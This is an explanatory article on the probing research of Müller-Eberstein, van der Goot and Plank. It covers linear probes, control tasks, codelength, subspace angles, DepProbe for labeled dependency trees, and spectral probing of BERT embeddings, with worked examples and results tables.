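# Barbara Plank and Max Müller-Eberstein on probing and language model training dynamics

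## What a probe measures, and how two probes can be compared

Probing is a way to find out what a language model encodes about language. A language model learns by predicting missing or next words in large amounts of text, without labels that mark the nouns or the subject of each verb. To test whether the trained model distinguishes nouns from verbs anyway, a researcher can train a probe, which is a second, much smaller model that uses the first model's internal numbers to predict whether a word is a noun or a verb.

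Between 2022 and 2023, Max Müller-Eberstein, Rob van der Goot and Barbara Plank published a series of probing studies on what a language model encodes about language and when during training it comes to encode it. Ivan Titov joined them for the last paper. Müller-Eberstein was then a doctoral student at the IT University of Copenhagen, with Plank as his main supervisor and van der Goot and Titov as co-advisors. His thesis, *Quantifying Linguistic Variation* (2024), collects the papers and gives the fullest account of the reasoning behind them. Plank is now a professor at LMU Munich and, as of 2026, president of the field's main professional body (Munich Center for Machine Learning, *Barbara Plank Becomes President of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, 2026).

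### Embeddings, layers and the linear probe

Most of the studies use BERT, a language model from 2018, or its multilingual version, mBERT. BERT splits a text into words and pieces of words and looks up a list of 768 numbers for each one. At layer 0, the word "bank" has the same list in every sentence, apart from information about its position. Twelve more layers then recompute each list using the rest of the text, so "bank" gets different numbers next to "river" than next to "loan". The list for one word or piece at one layer is called its embedding.

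An embedding is also a point in a space with 768 axes, and a linear probe tests whether the points for nouns lie in a different region from the points for verbs. The probe has 768 weights for each label. It multiplies each number in the embedding by the corresponding weight and adds up the products to get a score for the label. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the probe's weights until the correct labels in an annotated text receive high probabilities, while the language model stays fixed. If the model's parameters could change too, as they do in fine-tuning, a good result might reflect what the model learned from the annotated examples rather than information it already contained.

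The probe is much smaller than the model. For a task with two labels, a linear probe in the thesis has 1,538 parameters (768 weights and one constant for each label), while mBERT has 178 million.

### Why accuracy misleads

The obvious score for a probe is the share of words it labels correctly. The trouble is that a probe can score well on a model that has learned nothing. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, trained probes on copies of BERT at step 0, when the model has only its random starting values. On parts of speech these probes still reached an F1 score above 60%. (F1 combines how many of a label's cases the probe finds with how often it is right when it assigns that label; the authors average it over all labels, so that rare ones count as much as common ones.)

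Their likely explanation is memorization. An untrained model's numbers for "the" are random, but they are nearly the same at every occurrence. A probe trained on a thousand of these occurrences labeled "determiner" can learn to associate the numbers with the label.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might be a preposition in every sentence. No model could have learned these tags from text, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing each word's tag. They called this a control task and defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

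Hewitt and Liang tried it on ELMo, a slightly older model than BERT. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A neural network with one small hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was barely more accurate on the real tags but much better at memorizing random ones. They also ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network. The linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy there, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's second trained layer. Judging by accuracy alone, training seemed to have added almost nothing to that layer, but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network.

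This is a good reason to keep probes linear, but a linear probe may miss some of what a model encodes. On the harder task of finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words reached 89.0%, while a network with two hidden layers reached 93.9%. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the simpler probe cannot extract some of what ELMo encodes about sentence structure.

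Control tasks also have a weakness, because embeddings can help a probe predict the random tags. Embeddings encode the identity of the word, which alone determines its random tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model, and found that it got 74.48% of the random tags right, only about 20 points less than on the real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributed this contradiction to the assumption behind control tasks that embeddings cannot help with random tags, so all the accuracy must come from the probe.

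Researchers still use the test, usually in an adapted form. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applied it to LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A probe could easily exploit a state's position in the chain of reasoning, so the controls either assigned random labels by position or shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control.

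### Counting the cost of the probe

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) replace accuracy with description length as the measure. They start from a problem in which Alice has the embeddings of a text and the correct label for each word, while Bob has only the embeddings. The problem is to find how many bits Alice must send so that Bob can recover every label.

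With 16 possible labels and no help from the embeddings, she needs 4 bits per word. If she first sends Bob a probe that predicts the labels well, the labels themselves become much cheaper to send, but she has to pay for the probe. The codelength is the total bill. In the version that Müller-Eberstein and his co-authors use, it is

L = −E[ Σ log₂ p(y | x, θ) ] + KL(β ‖ γ)

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the labels, summed over all the words. If the probe θ, given the embedding x, assigns the correct label y a probability p, encoding that label takes −log₂ p bits. That is zero bits at p = 1, one bit at p = 0.5, and more than three at p = 0.1. The E stands for an average over probes, because the method trains a distribution β over possible probes instead of one probe with exact weights.

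The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the length of the code that describes the probe. It measures how far β departs from γ, a distribution that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand. Here γ favors weights close to zero, so each weight the probe needs makes the code longer, and a weight that must be exact adds more length than one that can be imprecise.

Suppose probes on two different models each label 1,000 words, and both always give the correct label a probability of 0.9. Their accuracy is the same, and so is the number of bits needed to encode the labels, which is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.152, per word and 152 in total. But the first model separates the labels clearly, so a simple probe that takes 300 bits to encode is enough, while the second needs a complicated probe that takes 1,200. Adding the bits for the labels and the probe gives codelengths of 452 and 1,352 bits. The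 shorter codelength shows that the first model encodes the labels more consistently, which accuracy alone would not reveal.

Voita and Titov found real cases like this. At ELMo's layer 0, their probe was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the codelength was 267,000 bits for the random tags and 163,000 for the real ones. They repeated the comparison with ten probe designs, and accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order in eight of them, while codelength never did. Codelength also distinguished a trained ELMo from one with random weights above layer 0 more clearly than accuracy did. At layer 1, part-of-speech accuracy was 97.8% for the trained model and only slightly lower, 95.7%, for the random one, but the random model's codelength was about 30% longer.

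Their results contain one exception, in coreference, the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. At ELMo's second layer, the trained model needed more bits than the random one (56,800 against 54,300), even though the probe on the trained model was more accurate. Voita and Titov also calculated codelength in a second way, in which Alice sends the labels in growing blocks and both sides retrain the probe after each block. This method gave the expected order, with 55,000 bits for the trained model and 65,000 for the random one. The later work on training uses the first method, so small differences in its codelengths call for some caution.

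### The probe as a subspace

In all of this, researchers train a probe, record its score and then discard it. The thesis's main idea is to keep the probe and study its weights.

Apart from its constant terms, a probe that sorts 768-number embeddings into 17 parts of speech is a matrix with 768 rows and 17 columns. Each column is a direction in the model's space, and a word's score for "noun" depends only on how far its embedding extends along the noun direction. Moving an embedding at right angles to all 17 directions changes no score, so the probe's output depends on at most 17 of the 768 dimensions. Müller-Eberstein treats the space spanned by these directions as the task's subspace.

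The subspace provides two kinds of information that a score cannot. Distances between words inside it reflect similarity in part of speech, whereas distances in the full space also reflect topic, language and everything else the model encodes. The degree to which two subspaces in the same model overlap suggests how much two tasks, or the same task in two languages, use the same information.

The authors measure the overlap with principal subspace angles. They first find an orthonormal basis for each probe's subspace, meaning a set of unit-length directions, all at right angles to each other, that span the same subspace as the probe's columns. These directions form the columns of two matrices, Q_A and Q_B, and the product M = Q_AᵀQ_B contains the cosine of the angle between each direction in the first basis and each direction in the second. A singular value decomposition of M then finds the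 best-aligned pair of directions, one from each subspace, then the best-aligned pair at right angles to those, and so on. The singular values are the cosines of the angles between the paired directions. Taking the arccosine gives the angles in degrees, from 0° when the paired directions coincide to 90° when they are at right angles.

For example, suppose that in three dimensions one probe uses the plane of axes 1 and 2, and another uses the plane of axis 1 and the diagonal halfway between axes 2 and 3. M then has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.71). Its singular values are 1 and 0.71, so the angles are 0° and 45°. This means the planes share a line and are tilted 45° from each other around it. *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) uses the mean of such angles to compare probes for different languages. In this example the mean would be 22.5°. The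 mean is convenient, but it doesn't distinguish one shared direction from a moderate tilt in both directions.

The measure depends only on the subspace that a probe's columns span, not on how the probe mixes its outputs. Doubling all the weights or adding the noun column to the verb column doesn't change that subspace, so the angles stay the same.

The angles between two probes depend on the model's coordinate system. If a second model encodes exactly what the first does, but with axes 2 and 3 exchanged, a probe that used axes 1 and 2 in the first model will use axes 1 and 3 in the second. The angles are then 0° and 90°, although both models hold the same information. Real models seem to differ in a similar way. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compared BERT models that had started from different random values, at the same step of training, and found angles consistently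 above 80°, which is about what chance gives. Two random 17-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space lie about 83° apart on average, and two 48-dimensional ones about 78°, so the same angle can mean different things for tasks with different numbers of labels.

According to the thesis, angles are meaningful within one model or along one training run, but not between unrelated models. Comparisons across models and languages use another kind of probe, built for that purpose, which learns how quickly the relevant information changes along a text.

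### What the measures are for

Linguists describe how languages and kinds of text differ in terms people can interpret, such as word order or genre, but these descriptions are hard to apply to millions of sentences. Distances between embeddings are easy to compute at that scale, but they don't show in what respect two sentences are alike. In his thesis, Müller-Eberstein wants to combine the two by using probed subspaces to measure how far two samples differ in a particular respect, such as syntax or genre. He applies the idea to differences between languages, domains (mostly genres) and tasks.

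A system trained on one language or genre usually does worse on another, and one practical use of probes is to estimate how much worse. Training a full system for every combination takes a lot of computation, but a probe takes little enough to try them all. The first test case was grammatical analysis, with a linear probe called DepProbe.

The other use of probes is to establish trust, which Müller-Eberstein, adopting an older definition, takes to mean knowing where a system's abilities come from and what it can do. His example is a user who asks a model for a polite email to a supervisor. Measuring in advance whether the model encodes enough syntax to write a well-formed sentence, and whether it distinguishes emails from academic papers and different levels of politeness, would give an estimate of what it can do. He acknowledges in the thesis, however, that a correlation between embeddings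 and a linguistic property does not prove that the model relies on that property.

Finding out where an ability comes from also requires studying a model during training. In a May talk, *The Emergence of Multilingual Representations*, Plank (2026) argued that following multilingual models through pre-training lets researchers see when linguistic information and concepts shared between languages emerge, and where the match between languages breaks down.

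## Reading labeled dependency trees out of a model

A dependency tree describes a sentence's grammar by attaching every word except the root to another word, its head, and naming the relation between the two. In "The cat chases mice", the root is "chases". "Cat" attaches to it as its subject and "mice" as its object, while "the" attaches to "cat" as its determiner. A parser is a program that produces such trees, usually after training on a treebank, a collection of sentences with their correct trees. Müller-Eberstein and his co-authors took their treebanks from Universal Dependencies, a project that annotates many languages with one shared set of relations.

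Two scores measure how good a parser's trees are. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words that get the right head, and the labeled attachment score (LAS) is the share that get both the right head and the right relation. A parser that attaches "mice" to "chases" but calls it the subject gets credit for that word in UAS but not in LAS. The official scoring rules, in Universal Dependencies' *Evaluation*, count punctuation marks as words. Müller-Eberstein and his co-authors also counted punctuation, although earlier probing studies had left it out.

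### The structural probe

A part-of-speech probe labels one word at a time, but a tree consists of links between words. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) addresses this by treating the tree as a set of distances. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. The accompanying blog post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". In this sentence, "chef" is one link away from "was", while "store" is four links away even though it is right next to "was".

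Their probe is a matrix that maps embeddings into a smaller space. Training adjusts the matrix to bring the squared distance between two words in that space as close as possible to their distance in the tree. To get a tree for a new sentence, the probe computes the distance between every pair of words and takes the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance.

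On English newspaper text, the probe recovered 79.8% of the links between words from BERT-base and 82.5% from BERT-large. Linking each word to the next recovers 48.9%, and a probe recovered 59.8% from ELMo's word vectors after they were passed through an untrained network. Giving the probe more than 64 or 128 dimensions did not improve the results.

But distance is the same in both directions, so the probe can link "chases" and "mice" without showing which is the head. Hewitt and Manning trained a separate probe for depth, the number of links between a word and the root. In 2020, Artur Kulmizev and colleagues combined distance and depth into a probe for directed trees, later known as DirProbe. Its trees still had no labels, so they could not be scored with LAS.

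### How DepProbe builds a tree

DepProbe, which Müller-Eberstein and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds relation labels to the dependency tree and uses one of them to find the direction of the edges, so it needs no depth probe. It consists of two matrices, B for the distances between words and L for their relations.

B does the work of the structural probe. It turns the 768 numbers of a word's embedding hᵢ into 128. For a sentence of N words, its loss (the quantity that training makes as small as possible) is

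(1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ | d(i, j) − ‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖ |

where d(i, j) is the number of links between words i and j. This formula uses the plain distance, whereas Hewitt and Manning had found that the squared distance worked better. Plain distances cannot reproduce every tree exactly. If a word has three dependents, each should lie at distance 1 from it and at distance 2 from the other two, and no arrangement of points satisfies that. With squared distances, three directions at right angles do. An inexact fit can still give the right links, however, because the tree depends only on which distances are smallest.

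L predicts the relations. Since every word has exactly one incoming link, the label of that link can serve as a label for the word itself: "cat" is a subject and "mice" is an object. L can therefore work like a part-of-speech probe, with 37 relations, one of which is "root", as its labels. The loss is

−(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(rᵢ | hᵢ)

where p(rᵢ | hᵢ) is the probability that L gives to the correct relation for word i. Training minimizes the sum of the two losses. B reads layer 6 of mBERT and L reads layer 7, because on English data those were the layers where the authors could recover the most links (78%) and the most relations (86%).

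To parse a sentence, DepProbe starts with the word that has the highest probability of being the root. It then finds the shortest distance between a word in the tree and a word outside it, attaches the outside word to the inside one, and labels it with its most probable relation other than "root". It repeats this until every word is in the tree.

Suppose that "chases" has the highest root probability in "The cat chases mice", and that the distances are 0.9 between "The" and "cat", 1.1 between "cat" and "chases", 1.0 between "chases" and "mice", and close to 2 or more for every other pair. "Mice" is nearest to "chases", so it joins the tree first. "Cat" joins next, also attached to "chases", and then "The" attaches to "cat", its nearest word. L labels these links object, subject and determiner, in that order, and the resulting tree is correct.

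Now suppose that L wrongly picks "mice" as the root. DepProbe attaches "chases" to "mice", "cat" to "chases" and "The" to "cat". These are the same three links, so a score that ignores direction is still 100%. But only "The" and "cat" have the right heads, so UAS is two out of four. "Mice" should be attached to "chases", which should be the root. In general, if all the links are right but the chosen root is k links from the correct one, k + 1 words get the wrong head.

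DepProbe has 126,720 weights, with 98,304 in B (768 × 128) and 28,416 in L (768 × 37). DirProbe has 197,000. The full parser used for comparison has 183 million trainable parameters because its training also changes mBERT. It took about two hours to train, while DepProbe took 15 minutes.

### Results in 13 languages

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained DepProbe and the full parser on treebanks for 13 languages, including Arabic, Basque, Finnish, Hindi, Japanese and Turkish. When they tested each on the language it was trained on, the parser averaged 88 LAS and 91 UAS, while DepProbe averaged 60 LAS and 67 UAS. DirProbe's UAS was 3 points higher than DepProbe's, which they attribute to its more complex method of assembling the tree.

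An LAS of 60 is too low for a practical parser, but it is high for two matrices applied to a model that was never trained on dependency trees. It is less clear how much of that score comes from the model. The paper reports no score for an untrained mBERT, which would show how much of DepProbe's score comes from memorization.

*Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023) provides better evidence on whether the probe merely exploits word meaning, for instance by guessing that mice are what gets chased. In it, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues replaced the content words of sentences in five languages with others that occur in the same grammatical position, which made the sentences nonsensical but left their trees unchanged. DepProbe kept most of its performance on these sentences, though its scores fell, more for heads than for relation labels. Scores fell more for models that predict the next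 word than for models like BERT, which predict masked words from the context on both sides.

DepProbe makes most of its errors on certain relations. It labels determiners, auxiliaries, case markers and conjunctions about as well as the full parser does. These are easy because they involve a small set of words with similar embeddings. It also identifies many subjects and, less reliably, objects, which is more informative because knowing that a word is a noun is not enough to tell the two apart. Copulas show how much the variety of words affects accuracy. In English, the copula is nearly always a form of "be", and DepProbe labels 85% of copulas correctly. In Japanese, where more words can fill the role and many of them also serve as auxiliaries, it labels 65% correctly.

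Clauses that act as subjects or objects are harder still, and so is the root, on which DepProbe is 14 points less accurate than the parser. DepProbe often confuses the main verb with the verb of a subordinate clause, and each such mistake also reverses links elsewhere in the tree. On all 13 test sets combined, DepProbe found the right head for 69.7% of words and the parser for 92.1%. Both did worse on very long links, especially DepProbe, but only 6.7% of links span more than ten words, so much of the gap comes from links of ordinary length.

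### Predicting which language to train on

For a language without a treebank, a developer can train a parser on another language and apply it unchanged. Results vary widely with the choice of training language. On Japanese, a parser trained on Japanese had an LAS of 93, while one trained on Arabic had 8. To test whether DepProbe could identify the language pairs that work well, the authors ran both systems on all 169 pairings of a training language and a test language and compared the scores.

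DepProbe's LAS correlated with the parser's at .97. The baseline prediction was the similarity between two languages' features in lang2vec, a database of language features such as word order and sound inventory, and its correlation was .86. A third predictor was the angles between the subspaces of probes trained on different languages, on the assumption that smaller angles mean better transfer.

They compared rankings using a weighted Kendall's τ, which gives more weight to the top ranks. It is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. The value (τ + 1)/2 estimates the probability that the better-ranked of two options is actually better. The last column gives this estimate for each predictor.

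| Predictor of the parser's LAS | Correlation | Weighted τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DepProbe's LAS | .97 | .88 | 94% |
| Similarity of language features | .86 | .72 | 86% |
| Angle between relation probes | .73 | .55 | 78% |
| Angle between distance probes | .68 | .42 | 71% |
| Angle between depth probes | .62 | .34 | 67% |

The angles between the relation probes predict transfer better than the other angles do. This may explain why DepProbe predicts the parser's UAS better than DirProbe does (a correlation of .94 against .91), even though DirProbe finds more heads within a language. Transfer seems to depend more on whether mBERT encodes subjects and objects in similar directions in both languages than on depth. But all the angles predict transfer less well than the language features do, so comparing subspaces can't replace running the probe.

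The abstract's claim that DepProbe "identifies the best source treebank 94% of the time" overstates the result. The 94% is (.88 + 1)/2, the chance of putting two languages in the right order, where guessing would give 50%. Finding the best of 12 possible training languages is much harder, and a guess would succeed one time in 12. A ranking of 12 languages contains 66 pairs, so a probe that swaps the top two and gets everything else right has 65 of the 66 pairs in order, or 98%, but still misses the best language.

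The 169 combinations also include 13 in which the training and test languages are the same. It is predictable without a probe that a parser trained on Finnish will do well on Finnish, and these cases raise the correlation because their scores are much higher than the rest (the parser's mean LAS is 88, against 35 when the languages differ). They raise the baseline's correlation too, because a language's features are identical to its own. So the advantage over the baseline, 94% against 86%, is probably a better guide to what DepProbe adds than the 94% alone.

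### Predicting which model to use

Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022), in *Sort by Structure*, used DepProbe to choose which pre-trained model to build a parser on when the language is already fixed. They tested nine languages, each with three multilingual models (mBERT, XLM-R and RemBERT) and one to three language-specific models, giving 46 combinations of language and model. DepProbe put 79% of pairs of models in the right order. Labels and directions added very little here, since a score based only on undirected links gave a τ of .57, compared with .58 for LAS.

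Most of the errors involved RemBERT. In Hebrew, the trees DepProbe extracted from RemBERT had an LAS of only 11.6, the lowest of the four models, but the parser built on it had the highest LAS, 90.5. RemBERT produced the best parser in four of the nine languages, but DepProbe never ranked it near the top. Without RemBERT, the share of correctly ordered pairs rose to 89%.

The published scores for every combination show that the probe's first choice is the best model in two of the nine languages, counting a tie in Finnish, and in six of nine without RemBERT. That choice is never more than 1.4 LAS points below the best model, while the worst choice in Ancient Greek is almost 15 points below. DepProbe therefore seems good at avoiding bad models but much less reliable at picking between good ones.

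RemBERT's poor results are not mainly due to it encoding syntax in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues tested this by training the parser's own non-linear output network on top of each frozen multilingual model. RemBERT still did worse than both mBERT and XLM-R in eight of the nine languages. In English its LAS was 56, against 74 for mBERT and 70 for XLM-R. The researchers concluded that RemBERT contains less information about dependencies before fine-tuning and acquires most of it during fine-tuning.

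They suspect the cause is that RemBERT, unlike most models, uses separate tables of word vectors to read words and to predict them. It also has 32 layers and more parameters to adjust than any of the other models, which may help it during fine-tuning. No comparable multilingual model with separate tables existed, so they could not isolate the cause. Either way, a probe on a frozen model can predict the result of fine-tuning only if the candidates gain roughly equally from it.

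### Reading the relation from two words

DepProbe's L predicts the label from the dependent word alone, so it still labels "mice" an object if B wrongly attaches "mice" to "cat". *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) proposed a probe that uses both the dependent and its head.

Their Polar Probe applies a single matrix to the difference between two words' embeddings, which gives an arrow from one word to the other. As in the structural probe, a short arrow means that the words are linked. The arrow's direction gives the relation, because training pushes arrows for the same relation to be parallel and arrows for different relations to be at right angles. The probe averages the training arrows for each relation, and labels a new link with the relation whose average arrow is most nearly parallel to it. The new arrow points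 either the same way as the average or the opposite way, and this shows which word is the head. Because the probe determines the head of each link separately, one wrong root cannot reverse a whole chain of links. But this rule does not guarantee that every word has exactly one head.

On English web text, the Polar Probe had an LAS of 70.2 with the larger version of BERT, 60.6 with Mistral-7B and 62.9 with Llama-2-7B. Diego-Simón and colleagues say it performs as well as DepProbe, which they call "more intricate and modular". The comparison is rough because they did not run both probes on the same model. In the closest available results, from *Sort by Structure*, DepProbe had an LAS of 64.5 with mBERT and 63.4 with the standard English BERT on a different part of the same treebank. The Polar Probe's results are also limited to English, so it is unknown how well it predicts transfer.

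Mistral and Llama are far larger than BERT, but their trees are worse, possibly because their representation of each word draws only on that word and the ones before it. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) also found moderate scores for large models. It trained structural probes on 13 models and recovered 56% to 67% of the links in the same English treebank, where DepProbe's B had recovered 78% from mBERT. The studies may differ in details such as how they treat punctuation.

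### Nearby words and deep structure

These scores are averages over ordinary text, where most links are short, so a probe that simply favored neighboring words would get many links right. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues therefore tested the structural probe and the Polar Probe on sentences that vary one factor at a time.

Putting adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", made both probes much less accurate. At a distance of three words, accuracy on the subject–verb link fell by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the Polar Probe declined more slowly. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the Polar Probe tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys", and it produced more wrong trees than right ones. The probes also did worse deeper in the tree, and in natural text they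 did no better than distances between the raw embeddings when the head was ten levels below the root.

A word's predictability made little difference, which agrees with DepProbe's performance on nonsense sentences. Overall, both probes were far more accurate than the raw embeddings or a baseline that links neighboring words. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the errors may occur because the training data contains mostly links between adjacent words, because the models encode syntax in a non-linear form, or because the models represent long and deep structures imperfectly. The tests cannot distinguish between these causes, so a probe's failure on a long link is weak evidence that the model does not represent it.

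*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the structural probe's accuracy by relation in five models. In all of them, average accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then leveled off. The probe was least accurate on links between clauses, such as the one from "burned" to "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". Distance partly explains this, and so does the variety of the head words, since the probe is less accurate on relations whose heads differ more in their embeddings. Rarity doesn't explain it, because the probe did much better on some relations that are about as rare.

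Neither study tested DepProbe, but its matrix B is trained on the same tree distances as the structural probe, so DepProbe probably has the same bias toward nearby words. Its errors on long links and subordinate clauses fit that pattern. L does not use distances between words, so the bias should affect DepProbe's choice of heads more directly than its choice of labels.

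## Learning which rates of change in a text matter for a task

The probes described so far ignore the order of a text's embeddings. A part-of-speech probe takes one word at a time, and DepProbe compares words in pairs. But some of what the embeddings encode changes faster over the course of a text than the rest. In a newsgroup post about rockets, the part of speech changes with almost every word, while the topic stays the same. If BERT encodes both, the part of speech should appear in the fast-changing part of the embeddings and the topic in the slow-changing part.

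Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020), in *Language Through a Prism*, used a standard tool from signal processing to separate information that changes quickly across a text from information that changes slowly. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022), in *Spectral Probing*, then had a probe learn which rates of change matter for a task, producing the task's spectral profile. Unlike subspace angles, these profiles can be compared across unrelated models.

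### Slow and fast components

Take one of the 768 numbers in BERT's embeddings and follow its value along a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), from x₀ to x₍N−1₎. The discrete cosine transform rewrites these values as a sum of N cosine waves, numbered from k = 0, which is constant, to k = N − 1, the fastest. The coefficient of wave k is

X_k = Σₙ xₙ cos[(π/N)(n + ½)k]

and the inverse transform recovers the original values:

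xₙ = X₀/N + (2/N) Σₖ≥₁ X_k cos[(π/N)(n + ½)k]

Setting some coefficients to zero before the inverse transform removes those waves, which is all that a filter does.

For the sequence 3, 1, 3, 1, the coefficients are 8, 1.08, 0 and 2.61. The constant component is the average, 8/4 = 2. Keeping only that component gives 2, 2, 2, 2, and removing it gives 1, −1, 1, −1. If these were values from an embedding, the first filter would keep what the whole text has in common, and the second what distinguishes each token from its neighbors.

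The formula also gives each wave's period, the number of positions it takes to repeat. Moving p positions along the text adds πkp/N to the angle inside the cosine, and a full cycle is 2π, so wave k repeats every 2N/k positions. In a text of 512 tokens, the longest that BERT accepts, wave 1 has a period of 1,024 tokens and completes half a cycle. Wave 8 has a period of 128 tokens, and wave 511 has a period of just over 2.

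### From fixed bands to a learned filter

Tamkin and colleagues divided the 512 components into five bands. They kept one band at a time and trained a linear probe on the filtered embeddings. Parts of speech were easiest to predict from the fastest band and newsgroup topics from the slowest. A third task, classifying utterances in a conversation as apologies, hedges and so on, worked best with the middle band.

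They named the bands after linguistic units, from "word" to "document", but the periods they gave are too short. They gave wave 8 a period of 32 tokens instead of 128, because they calculated the number of cycles in the text by doubling the wave's number instead of halving it. The "word" band therefore covers periods of about 2 to 8 tokens, not 1 to 2.

Fixed bands are also limiting because the useful frequencies may not be adjacent, a task may need some of them only weakly, and testing every combination is impossible. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues therefore learned a weight between 0 and 1 for each frequency. They transform each of the 768 sequences, multiply each coefficient X_k by the weight for frequency k, and transform the result back. A linear probe then predicts the labels from the filtered embeddings. Every step is differentiable, so they could train the filter and the probe together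 while keeping BERT fixed. The filter adds only 512 parameters because all 768 dimensions share the same weights.

A shorter text has fewer components, so the probe averages neighboring weights, in groups of four for a text of 128 tokens. This keeps the periods aligned. Wave 10 of a 128-token text repeats every 25.6 tokens, as does wave 40 of a 512-token text, and the weight for wave 10 is the average of the four weights starting at wave 40. However, averaging limits what can be learned from short texts about the slowest waves. In a 16-token text, the constant component is weighted by the average of the first 32 weights, so training on such texts alone can't show which of the 32 matter.

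The first experiments repeated two of the English tasks with the standard English BERT, using 48 part-of-speech tags and 20 newsgroup topics. The periods below come from the formula 2N/k for a text of 512 tokens.

| Filter | Components | Period in tokens | Parts of speech | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–1 | constant and 1,024 | 21.9% | 71.2% |
| Mid-low | 2–8 | 128–512 | 21.8% | 18.4% |
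| Mid | 9–33 | 31–114 | 26.2% | 5.6% |
| Mid-high | 34–129 | 8–30 | 48.6% | 5.6% |
| High | 130–511 | 2–8 | 90.6% | 5.6% |
| None | all | all | 95.8% | 41.3% |
| Learned | weighted | weighted | 95.9% | 72.1% |

For parts of speech, the learned filter beats unfiltered embeddings by 0.1 points, which is too small to matter, but it beats the high band by about 5 points. It gave the most weight to fast components but also kept many slower ones, and the authors suggest this is because some words are ambiguous without the context of the sentence. That is plausible, although the weights alone don't prove it. Training doesn't penalize keeping a frequency, so a weight can stay high just because removing that frequency wouldn't help.

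For topics, the learned filter kept only the slowest components and raised accuracy by 30.8 points. Tamkin and colleagues had already found a large gain from the low band, and suggested that the faster variation in the original embeddings may interfere with the probe.

### Seven tasks in six languages

The main study used mBERT and covered German, English, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. Three of the seven tasks label individual words: parts of speech, dependency relations, and named entities (people, places and organizations). The other four give one label to a whole text: whether an answer to a question is correct; whether a product review is positive, neutral or negative; which of 30 product categories a review belongs to; and whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (inference).

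| Task | Unfiltered | Learned filter | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 92.4% | 92.5% | 0.1 |
| Dependency relations | 78.6% | 79.3% | 0.7 |
| Named entities | 88.0% | 88.1% | 0.1 |
| Question answering | 62.9% | 67.1% | 4.2 |
| Sentiment | 57.4% | 64.3% | 6.9 |
| Topic | 27.1% | 37.2% | 10.1 |
| Inference | 44.1% | 56.3% | 12.2 |

These are averages over the six languages. The four whole-text tasks improved in every language, by at least 3.6 points, while the word-level tasks barely changed.

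The profiles divide in the same way, with the word-level tasks keeping much of the spectrum. Tagging parts of speech relies most on the fastest components, and identifying dependency relations relies most on the mid-high band. Recognizing named entities relies somewhat more on slow components than the other two tasks do. The sentiment, topic and inference tasks rely almost entirely on the slowest components. Question answering has a similar profile but keeps more of the mid-low band and a little of the faster components, perhaps because a single detail can make an answer wrong.

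The authors say that dependency relations have this profile because they span several words. The corrected periods fit this explanation less well, since the mid-high band covers periods of 8 to 30 tokens, while most dependency links connect words that are close together. The label may depend on the surrounding clause as well as the linked word, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### Averaging over the text

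The large gains on whole-text tasks probably come mostly from averaging. The study scores every token separately, even when the label applies to the whole text. Without a filter, the probe has to predict the topic of a newsgroup post from the embedding of a single token, which may be "the" or a comma. When only the slowest components remain, every position holds roughly the average of the whole post, so the prediction at "the" can also use information from words such as "rocket" and "orbit".

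In English, the low band accounts for 29.9 of the 30.8 points gained on topics, although it contains only the average and one wave that completes half a cycle. Learning the weights added the other 0.9. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues remark that their profiles explain why mean-pooled embeddings, which are averages over a text, can work well for such tasks. They did not train a probe on those averages, so it is unclear how much the learned filter improves on them in the other five languages or on the other tasks.

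The result still isn't trivial, because averaging helps only if the embeddings of different words point in a consistent direction for the same topic, and the experiments show that they do. But much of the 30-point gain comes from letting the probe use many embeddings at once, so the gain doesn't mean that the filter uncovered topic information that a linear probe couldn't find in the individual embeddings.

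### How similar the profiles are

The authors compare two profiles by adding up the differences between their weights and converting the total into an overlap between 0% and 100%. Profiles for different languages overlapped by 94% to 98%, even for pairs as different as Japanese and English. The authors conclude that spectral profiles could describe tasks in a way that holds across languages.

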